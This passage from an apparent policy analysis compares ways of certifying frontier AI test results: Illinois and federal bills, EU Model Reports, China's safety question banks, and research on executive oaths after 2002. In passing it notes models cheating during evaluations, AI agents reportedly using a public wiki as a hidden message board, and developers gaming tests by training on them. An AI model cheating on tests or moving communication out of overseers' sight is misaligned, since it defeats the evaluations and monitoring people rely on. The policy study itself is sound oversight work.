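Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have the developer itself certify something other than a test result. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it met certain conditions. Critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

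A developer could qualify for this shield by publishing a safety protocol, following it before releasing the model and publishing a transparency report. A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements, or by signing an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement with the agency would have to let it study and evaluate the developer's models, and let the government release information about its evaluations of public models.

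A developer that chose the federal agreement would file a certification with the Illinois Attorney General that the agreement existed and met these conditions. The bill bans materially false statements and material omissions in the certification, but does not name an officer to sign it or set a fine for lying. The main deterrent would presumably be the risk of losing the shield if a court found that the agreement did not qualify.

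The Attorney General could easily check this certificate by asking the agency for the agreement. But the certificate would reveal very little, because the developer would be attesting to the agency's access and not to what the agency found. A developer could truthfully file it even after the agency had found serious dangers in its model. Yet an agreement to let officials test its models could protect a company from billions in damages that it might otherwise owe.

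### The shortage of auditors and standards

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objects to mandatory audits, arguing that there are no standards for auditing frontier AI and no accredited auditors. This is a particular problem for Illinois, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". If the AI industry has none, it is unclear what an auditor must do to comply. The FRONTIER Act's wording is looser and calls for generally accepted "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods".

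Even supporters of private oversight seem to accept that the AI auditing profession hardly exists. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's proposed federal framework assumes a system of private assessors that would have to be built from scratch.

One reply to NetChoice is that many compliance questions do not need a special standard. An auditor can read a company's records and talk to its staff to find out whether it ran a promised test, on which version of the model, and before which release. NetChoice's objection is stronger when the promise is vague. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company had "managed" a risk responsibly, and the company could hire the more lenient one the next year. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but the prospect of being rehired can influence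 an auditor just as a bonus can.

The other reply is that a legal duty creates demand for auditors, and organisations will train them and develop standards once developers have to pay for audits. Illinois allowed almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. California's abandoned version would not have required audits until 2030. The FRONTIER Act would allow only a year between enactment and compliance audits, and it has no licensing system for auditors.

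The bill addresses the objection more directly for verifiers. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, and each licence applicant would have to explain its methods, its staff's technical qualifications and how it would keep up with new models. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one that could take on clients. If no applicant qualified, those developers could go without verification indefinitely.

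Independence may be harder to find than technical skill. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, yet the people who know most about testing frontier models often work for developers, used to work for them or have friends who do. SE Gyges criticised METR for such ties. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many verifiers there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. Nat Purser, policy director at AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI audits, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but wanted improvements, according to Capitol Releases.

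Illinois's audits may never begin if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before 2028. The act's sponsors want it to override state requirements on frontier AI audits, transparency and incident reporting, and their summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Illinois planned instead to let developers comply with its requirements by following a designated federal law, as long as that law required equivalent audits.

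A competing federal proposal would leave states free to demand more. On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. Maloy says in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), that the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. The announcement does not mention a signature by a company officer, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

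## The European Union and China: test results sent to the regulator

In the European Union and China, developers send detailed test results to the state, and the public sees little of them. An American auditor would report mainly to the developer that hired it. California also collects confidential summaries, but only of the risks from internal use, while the European and Chinese filings cover models and services that companies release. The EU asks for evidence about catastrophic risks and does not require a signature. China tests mainly for politically sensitive, discriminatory or unlawful answers, and its 2024 rules had managers sign the results.

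### What a Model Report contains

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, that companies can follow to show they comply. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for each signatory to send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

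The report must include all test results that help explain the model's systemic risks. For each test, the developer describes the tasks, the scoring, how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and how the scores compare with those of humans and other versions of the model. The Code's examples of suitable tests include trials with human participants. A developer that had run the trial with 153 novices would therefore have to report its results for cell culture and the intermediate steps, as well as the completion rates.

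The developer must also attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. If a model cheated in one run out of 50, five samples would have only about a 10% chance of including a cheating run. The AI Office can ask for more, and 50 samples would raise the chance to 64%. A developer that already knew about the cheating would have to include an example if the cheating materially affected the assessment of a risk.

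The company then has to justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and state which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. If its Model Report relied on the model's limited capabilities, which was METR's main reason for accepting Anthropic's "low" rating, the company would have to name the new capabilities that would undermine the argument.

Companies must also outline their plans for the next six months, including how more advanced models may differ from current ones. This could give officials some warning of a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which would not need its own report while only employees used it.

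No commitment in the Code requires a named person to sign the report. A report is final once it has received any approvals the company's own procedures require. The Code expects companies to make particular executives responsible for risk, including one who does not also run research or product development, but that executive does not have to vouch for any number in the report.

### When the report arrives and who can read it

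The company must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Under the Code, the company does not have to wait for approval. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the justification for releasing the model but need not include the test results, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before officials see them.

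Companies must update the report when something materially undermines the justification, such as a serious incident. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. Companies list what has changed and why in each update, and send it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

The public is entitled to much less of this information. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish one for a model that the Code counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. California's SB 53 has no such condition, so some of the summaries Europeans can read may have been published because of that law.

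The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way.

### What a false answer costs

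The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of the Commission's powers, notes that these fines cover false, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, and refusals to give officials access to a model. The fines apply to companies that act "intentionally or negligently". As in California, a company can therefore be fined for an honest but careless error, but no individual risks prison.

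The rule on misleading information applies to answers to official requests. If a company put an invented score in a Model Report that it sent without being asked, the Commission would presumably have to treat this as a breach of the company's underlying duty to assess risks. The maximum fine would be the same. Officials could also simplify the case by formally requesting the score, because the rule would then cover the company's answer.

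The maximum European fine for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover is €300 million, or 3% of turnover, compared with California's $1 million per violation. In the invented example used for SB 1047, a lie earned the company $50 million and the overall chance of a fine was 10%. With the maximum European fine, the expected penalty would exceed that gain only if the company's annual turnover were above about $16.7 billion, since 10% of 3% of that sum is $50 million. A smaller developer might therefore still profit from lying, even under this much harsher law.

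### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now impose fines, evaluate models before release, and restrict access to them, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Later amendments did not postpone these powers. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, delayed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

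On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Cornelißen reports that they went to more than 30 companies, most of which had not yet been in informal contact with the AI Office. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about their duties. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and a Commission spokesman said that the EU could recall a model in extreme cases.

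The first real dispute is over the summer's cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and demanded more information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

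*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies as of December 6. Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could begin that month. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to support full enforcement.

The AI Office may struggle to review everything it can demand. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers took effect. Each Model Report could contain dozens of tests, and a specialist might need days to check a single biology trial properly.

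### China's question banks

In China, a company that offers generative AI to the public must assess the service's safety and submit a report when it files the service with the authorities. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document (TC260-003) from the national cybersecurity standards committee, explains how. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that took effect on November 1, 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

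Both texts list the same 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers from services where mistakes are especially harmful, such as medical services.

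The company writes three sets of questions and tests the model on random samples from them.

| Questions | Minimum number written | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

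The third set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every political question. The 2024 document requires three separate samples for the first test, one checked by people, one by keywords and one by a classification model. The 2025 standard combines the last two into a single technical check. It keeps only the 90% rule in its main text and moves the question bank sizes and refusal rates to an appendix labelled "for reference".

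The companies must also check their training data. When people check a sample of 4,000 items, at least 96% must be free of the listed risks, and when software checks a larger sample, at least 98% must be.

### A chatbot that passes

Suppose a chatbot gives 908 acceptable answers to the 1,000 questions in the first test. It refuses 287 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and 14 of the 300 it should answer. Its results are 90.8%, 95.7% and 4.7%, so it passes all three tests. If it had refused three fewer of the questions it should refuse, its refusal rate would have been 94.7% and it would have failed the second test.

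But a pass is weak evidence of safety on any particular risk. The company must write at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only the minimum 50 on terrorism, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot that promoted terrorism in all 25 answers and answered every other question safely would score 97.5%.

This chatbot might also pass the refusal test. The question bank for that test needs at least 20 questions on each of the 17 risks, and about 12 of the 20 would appear in a sample of 300. A chatbot that answered all 12 and refused everything else it should would have a refusal rate of 96%. A minimum score for each risk would solve the problem, but neither text has one.

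The company also has a lot of freedom in choosing questions. The minimums for individual risks add up to 1,130 questions (17 times 50, plus 14 times 20). The company can distribute the other 870 as it likes, and it would be tempted to write them about risks its model handles well.

A company can also pass by luck. If a model gives acceptable answers to 89% of a bank of 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 will still show 90% or more about 9% of the time. Neither text limits how often a company may draw a new sample, so a company that kept redrawing could probably get the result it needs. The EU's requirement to report all relevant results would make this harder, provided the company followed it.

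### Three signatures, no oath

Under the 2024 document, a company that assesses itself needs at least three signatures on the report, from its legal representative, the manager in charge of the whole assessment, and the manager in charge of the part that deals with legality. A legal representative who also holds one of the other roles may sign for both, so two people could provide all three signatures. The signature rule does not apply if the company hires an outside agency to do the assessment.

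The managers sign a report that marks each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and gives supporting evidence. They can honestly sign a report that records failures, because the overall conclusion may be that the service only partially meets the requirements.

Their signatures differ from an oath because the 2024 document includes no declaration that the contents are true and no penalty for lying. Other Chinese laws may punish people who file false reports, but the signatures mainly record who was responsible. If a company reported a 95% refusal rate that its engineers had never measured, investigators would know from the signatures which managers to question first, whereas in Europe they would have to work out who had approved the Model Report.

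The current standard, from 2025, does not require signatures, but the authorities may still ask for them when a company files.

| | EU Model Report | Chinese assessment (2024 document) |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | No named person | Legal representative, head of the assessment, head of its legal part |
| What it asserts | The model's risks are acceptable, for these reasons and with these results | The service does or does not conform to each provision |
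| Who reads it | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The filing authority |
| If it is false | A fine on the company | No penalty in the document itself |

### What the regulators learn and outsiders don't

The AI Office may already be able to answer a question about OpenAI that the Midas Project could not settle. The Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to show how its practices align with the Code, and the framework includes tiers for loss of control. If OpenAI followed the Code when it released GPT-6 Astra in Europe, its Model Report should show whether the model has a tier for loss of control, but Californians who want to know whether OpenAI broke its promise can't read that report.

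China's authorities learn less about catastrophic risks than readers of a good system card. The 2024 document told companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological and chemical weapons, but it set no tests for these abilities. The 2025 standard omits the passage. A company could follow every step without finding out whether its model helps novices build a virus. But the authorities receive evidence about training data and political content that American system cards rarely include.

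Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether companies report on time. On September 5, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesman would not say when. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks, and that the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

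A confidential channel also doesn't guarantee that officials hear first. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament as a member, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to 高. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know that their model was involved. Companies report what happened "to the best of their knowledge", which protects those that report early and honestly but could also reward those that don't investigate thoroughly.

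The Code gives some outsiders another way to check. Signatories must let an adequate number of independent evaluators test their most capable released models free of charge, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A company can't normally block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. But the companies set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, and the evaluators may never see the Model Report.

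### How developers have responded

So far there is little evidence that either system has made developers test more carefully. Most leading Western developers signed the Code, but this shows only that they preferred it to proving compliance another way. The AI Office has complained about inadequate disclosures, which suggests that even signatories do not volunteer everything officials want.

The developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft China's 2025 standard. They know what is technically feasible, but they have an interest in thresholds that their own models can meet. In a note to its translation of the standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models.

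The 2025 standard recommends that companies build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. This is a sensible way to fix known problems, but it could narrow safety work to the questions on the test. Nothing in the standard stops a company from training on the same questions it uses for its official assessment, and a high score may then show only that the model has learned the answers. Updating the banks every month, as the appendix advises, would help if the new questions were different enough. There is no public count of how many companies train on their own test questions, and outside researchers can't easily produce one because companies don't have to publish the questions or the results.

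The Code calls for open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour, using methods that improve as the science does, so European developers have no fixed list of questions to train on. The drawback is that each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A European official must therefore decide whether the company's threshold is reasonable before checking results against it, whereas a Chinese official can check a result of 908 out of 1,000 against a national threshold.

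## Sworn company accounts and honesty oaths: does swearing change what people say?

Chinese managers signed their test results without an oath, and there is little evidence on whether signing made the results more accurate. The evidence on company accounts is better. In the summer of 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to reports they had already published. Because the order had a fixed date and a fixed list of companies, economists could compare what happened before and after it. Psychologists and economists have since tested oaths on thousands of individuals, with smaller stakes but much better controls.

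### The order of June 27, 2002

The energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and on June 25, 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted misstating its accounts by $3.8 billion. Two days later, the SEC ordered the chief executive and chief finance officer of each of 947 companies to sign a statement before a notary, in most cases by August 14. All the companies had more than $1.2 billion in revenue in their last financial year.

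The SEC's *Statement Under Oath of Principal Executive Officer and Principal Financial Officer* (2002) set the wording of the oath. Officers swore that, to the best of their knowledge and after reviewing their company's reports, none contained an untrue statement of a material fact or a misleading omission. The oath covered the latest annual report and all later quarterly reports, announcements of major events and formal documents for shareholder votes. Officers also had to swear whether they had reviewed the statement with the board's audit committee.

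An officer who couldn't sign this statement had to swear to the facts that would make it incorrect, and the SEC published whichever statement the officer made. Officers could also correct a report before swearing to it, because the form made an exception for anything "corrected or supplemented" in a later report. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on August 15 that Bristol-Myers Squibb, a drug company, and Household International, a consumer lender, were among the companies disclosing accounting problems under pressure from the SEC.

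The SEC was strict about the wording. In its answers to companies' questions, it warned that if officers forgot to list a covered report, it might treat their statement as an explanation of why they couldn't sign. This strictness probably helps explain why counts of compliance differ. Griffin (2003), in a study with David Lont that he sent to the SEC, found that 631 of the 695 companies due on August 14 met the deadline. By the end of the next day, only 334 statements satisfied the rules, and the rest needed more analysis or information.

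The SEC estimated that each response would take about 25 hours. That is too little time to audit a company with over $1 billion in revenue, so an officer who wanted to check mostly had to ask other people whether they knew of anything wrong.

### The certificates that replaced the oath

Congress made certification permanent a month later with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 30, 2002. Since then, the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company that files reports with the SEC have had to certify each annual and quarterly report under sections 302 and 906 of the Act. Neither certificate is sworn, but section 906 makes it a crime for an officer to knowingly sign a false one, much as an oath would. The table is based on the SEC's form and the text of both sections in the U.S. Code.

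| | 2002 order | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Once, under oath | Every annual and quarterly report | Every annual and quarterly report with financial statements |
| What the signer asserts | No material falsehood or misleading omission | The same, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances and the signers maintain and evaluate its controls | The report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances |
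| Qualifier | "To the best of my knowledge" | "Based on the officer's knowledge" | None |
| If the signer knows it is false | Perjury and securities law | No penalty in the section itself, but the SEC can sue | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if wilful |

An officer who signs inaccurate accounts believing them to be accurate commits no crime under section 906, because both of its penalties require the signer to know that the report doesn't meet the section's requirements. The section doesn't define the difference between a "willful" false certification and a merely knowing one, although willfulness doubles the maximum prison sentence.

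Section 302 partly addresses the problem of executives who avoid learning about errors. The signers must certify that they have designed controls to ensure that others in the company bring them material information, and that they have evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days. They must also have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. An officer who has avoided the evidence can still truthfully say that they knew of no error, but will find it harder to say that they had a working system for finding out.

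Under Section 304 of the Act, if misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief finance officer must repay any bonuses they received, and any profits they made from selling the company's shares, in the 12 months after it published the false figures. The text doesn't require the misconduct to be theirs. Such a rule removes the officer's gain without requiring proof of what the officer knew. The need for that proof was the weak point in the deterrence calculation for SB 1047.

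### Four studies of the 2002 oath

Most of the research on the order uses share prices. If investors doubted a company's accounts and the oath reassured them, the company's shares should have risen more than the market.

In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2002) counted 688 companies as due to certify by August 14 and compared those that did with those that didn't. They found no significant change in share prices, trading volume or volatility for either group, and called certification a "non-event". Bruce Haslem told his employer, Florida State University (2007), that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad."

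Griffin and Lont looked at 645 of the same companies and disagreed. They measured how far each share moved relative to the market, in either direction:

response = |company's return − market's return| ÷ normal variation in that gap

For each company, Griffin and Lont compared the share price response around its certification in 2002 with the response around its equivalent filings from 1995 to 2001. They measured the response as the gap between the share's return and the market's, in either direction, divided by the normal variation. If a share rises 1% on a day when the market falls 1%, and the normal variation is 1.6%, the response is 2 ÷ 1.6, or 1.25. A share that fell 3% on the same day would get the same score. From the day before filing to the day of filing, the measure rose by 0.224 in 2002, compared with 0.099 in the earlier years.

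Most of the 2002 increase came from companies that filed on August 14, for which the rise was 0.528. For companies that filed on other days, it was 0.110, which could easily be due to chance. Griffin and Lont also found larger price movements around the order, the passage of the Act and the SEC's proposal to extend certification to all companies. They interpret these movements as a sign of uncertainty about what certification would cost. In his letter, Griffin warned the SEC that if the uncertainty lasted, companies might have to pay more to raise money.

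Some of this evidence is open to doubt. The window around the SEC's order runs from June 26 to June 28, immediately after WorldCom's admission, when investors had good reason to reconsider how much they trusted other companies' accounts. Subtracting the market's average movement would not remove a shock that hit some companies much harder than others. When Griffin and Lont compared companies with their own industries instead of the whole market, the August 14 effect fell from 0.175 to 0.125 in their regression and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

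Two other studies found that share prices rose. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) reports positive average returns for companies that certified by August 14. The gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell these shares also narrowed. Dealers widen that gap when they fear that the other side knows more than they do, so the narrowing suggests that outsiders felt better informed. The gains were larger at the companies investors had most reason to doubt: those under investigation, those that counted revenue aggressively, and clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

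Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, tested the same idea on 40 banking groups, whose loans are hard for outsiders to value. On the days they certified, their shares rose 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more than expected, which was not statistically significant. But the first two banks to certify, on July 31, gained more than 2%, and banks that had not yet certified gained about half a percent or more on the same day. Hirtle suggests investors saw the first two sign and concluded the others would too. Adding the July 31 gain to each bank's gain on the day it certified gives a total of 0.85% to 1%.

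Adding the two days together is reasonable, but Hirtle did it after seeing the pattern by date, and choosing the days afterwards can sometimes produce an effect that isn't there. Two other results make chance a less likely explanation. The 25 next-largest banking groups, which the order did not cover, had no significant gains on those days. Among the certifying banks, gains were larger for those with more hard-to-assess business loans and those on which the credit-rating agencies disagreed. Analysts' profit forecasts for the certifying banks also moved closer together over the following year, relative to forecasts for the smaller banks.

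| Study | Companies | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 688 due on August 14 | Certifiers and non-certifiers | No significant reaction |
| Griffin and Lont | 645 due on August 14 | The same companies in 1995–2001 | Larger price movements |
| Chang and colleagues | Companies that certified by August 14 | Before and after certification, and suspect companies against others | Gains, largest at suspect companies |
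| Hirtle | 40 banking groups | 25 smaller groups outside the order | Gains of 0.85% to 1% |

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. If half the companies gain 2% and the other half lose 2%, the average return is zero, but the average size of the movement, ignoring direction, is 2%. So Bhattacharya and colleagues could find no gain even though Griffin and Lont found a reaction. According to Hirtle, the published version of Griffin and Lont's study, *Taking the Oath* (2005), also found no significant average gain or loss.

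Hirtle notes that every company that failed to certify on time was either in bankruptcy proceedings or already notorious for accounting problems, so investors learned almost nothing from the failures. Griffin and Lont add that Bhattacharya and colleagues judged volatility against a period that included the days of the event, which makes an unusual day look more normal. They also point out that the study did find unusual volatility on August 14.

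The results for banks and for suspect companies are compatible with the finding of no effect for companies in general. Investors had no reason to pay more for a company whose accounts they already believed. Suppose they thought there was a 5% chance that a bank's accounts hid a loss worth 20% of its value. They would mark its shares down by 1% (5% of 20%), and an oath that removed the suspicion would raise the price by about that much, which is close to what Hirtle found. For a company with a 0.1% chance of hiding such a loss, the gain would be 0.02%, which is far too small to detect.

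The signer's position may also affect how much investors trust an oath. Zhang and Wiersema (2009) found larger share price gains when the chief executive owned more of the company's shares and sat on more outside boards. These executives may have more to lose from a scandal.

All of these studies measure what investors believed. A rising share price can show that an oath reassured them, but not that the accounts were accurate or that the officer would have reported anything different without the oath. At least one chief executive swore on August 14 to accounts that were grossly false.

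### The oath at HealthSouth

Richard Scrushy ran HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals. On August 14, 2002, he swore that its annual report for 2001 contained no untrue statement of a material fact. The following March, the SEC alleged in a complaint that the report had overstated profits by at least 4,700%. The fraud eventually came to about $2.7 billion.

The new rules did affect one of his subordinates. Weston Smith, the finance chief, testified that he resisted certifying the accounts that August and threatened to quit, but then gave in and signed. Seven months later he went to the prosecutors. He pleaded guilty to several crimes, including the first false certification charged under section 906.

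Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. His lawyers said his subordinates had committed the fraud and hidden it from him. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

The prosecution easily proved that the accounts were false, but it also had to prove that Scrushy knew, and its witnesses were confessed criminals hoping for shorter sentences. In 2009 an Alabama judge, applying the lower standard of proof in civil cases, found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion. A certificate with a criminal penalty is therefore weakest against a chief executive who leaves no written evidence and can blame subordinates.

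Convictions under section 906 have remained rare, partly because prosecutors seldom need the section. If they can prove that an executive knew the accounts were false, they can usually also prove securities fraud, which carries up to 25 years in prison under the U.S. Code, compared with 20 for a wilful false certification. AI test results would be different, because a developer that lies about a biology trial may not have defrauded any investor.

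### What changed inside companies

Executives who have to sign for figures prepared by thousands of other people usually want signed assurances themselves. Many companies now ask division heads and local accountants to certify their parts of the accounts to the chief executive, a practice known as sub-certification. At an AI developer, the head of biological testing might sign for the trial with 153 novices before an officer signed for the company. These internal certificates rarely become public, so it is hard to know how often they uncover a problem. They would not have stopped the fraud at HealthSouth, because the finance chiefs took part in it.

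Companies began to admit weaknesses in their controls. Ge and McVay's *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2005) covers 261 companies that disclosed at least one serious weakness after the Act took effect. The weaknesses tended to come from spending too little on accounting staff and systems. The disclosures were true and embarrassing, and many companies would probably not have volunteered them.

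But a later study by Rice and Weber, *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), looked at companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had disclosed a weakness while the accounts were wrong, and that share fell over the years. Some of the officers may have known about the weaknesses and lied. Others presumably signed without finding out, which section 302 was supposed to prevent.

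The Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that the share of listed companies announcing a restatement, a correction to their published accounts, had grown from 3.7% in 2002 to 6.8% in 2005. Accounts may have become worse, or companies may have begun to look harder for errors. The second seems likelier, because a recent law had made executives and auditors check. The number of restatements peaked in 2006 and then fell for years, as one would expect if companies had cleared up old errors.

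*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that before the Act, companies increasingly inflated their profits through accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay. After the Act, they did this less but more often changed the business itself to reach a target, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An officer can truthfully certify the resulting profit. Certifying AI test scores would encourage similar behaviour, because a developer could train its model to do well on the certified test and then truthfully swear to the score.

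None of these findings isolates the effect of the signature, because the Act also created a regulator for auditors, made companies have their controls audited, and protected whistleblowers. *The Wall Street Journal* found only a "few stray weeds" in the first round of certifications. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) reports that companies that volunteered a certification were less likely to inflate their profits. But honest companies may have been more willing to sign, so this doesn't show that requiring a signature would have made the others honest.

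### Oaths in the laboratory

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly selecting who is asked to take an oath. In *Truth Telling Under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019), participants could earn more money by sending another person a false message. Some first signed a solemn oath to tell the truth, which they were free to decline and could break without punishment.

The result depended on how the experimenters described the choice. When the instructions used neutral language, as in most such experiments, the oath had only a weak effect. When the instructions described a false message as a lie, the oath cut lying by half. People under oath also took longer to decide in both versions. An oath seems to work better when people can't pretend that a false statement isn't a lie. This is an argument for having an officer certify a plain sentence such as "these figures are true" rather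 than compliance with a whole framework.

In *Who'll Stop Lying Under Oath?* (2020), Jacquemet and his colleagues had participants earn money and declare it for tax. The oath reduced the number of people who hid part of their income, and those who responded to it generally became completely honest. It made no difference to the number who lied as much as they could. If executives are similar, an oath would help most with an officer who might misstate a result slightly and least with someone like the person accused of a 4,700% overstatement.

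In the largest trial, reported in *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (2024), Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 oaths that 44 experts had proposed and selected. They randomly assigned 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to one of the oaths or to no oath before a tax game with real money. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no statistically significant effect.

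The experts predicted the results better than laypeople did, but neither group could pick out the most effective oaths in advance. A legislature drafting an oath for AI developers would also be guessing, so it could first test several versions on people who write technical reports for a living, for much less than a criminal trial costs.

Such guesses can go badly wrong, as a finding about where people sign a form shows. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, reported that people were more honest if they signed at the top, before filling in the form, than if they signed at the bottom. In one laboratory experiment, 37% of those who signed first exaggerated their results, compared with 79% of those who signed last. In a field experiment with 13,488 car-insurance customers, the paper reported that those who signed first admitted to driving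 about 10% more miles. Several government agencies moved the signature line on their forms.

Eight years later the same researchers and two others published *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), which found no effect in six new experiments with 5,794 participants, including 1,235 in a close repeat of the original laboratory study. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that someone had invented the mileage figures in the insurance data. For example, the data showed customers as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the next month.

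The retraction concerns the position of a signature, and the later oath experiments don't depend on it. But participants in those experiments promised to be honest before they had anything to hide. The officers in 2002 swore to reports that were already public, and an officer certifying an AI test would usually sign after the result was known. By then the officer may be defending a launch date worth millions, and may be signing for work that other people did. The moral effect of an oath could well be smaller than it was in the laboratory. However, no participant risked prison, and that threat could make officers more honest.

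### What Anthropic's officers would have to certify

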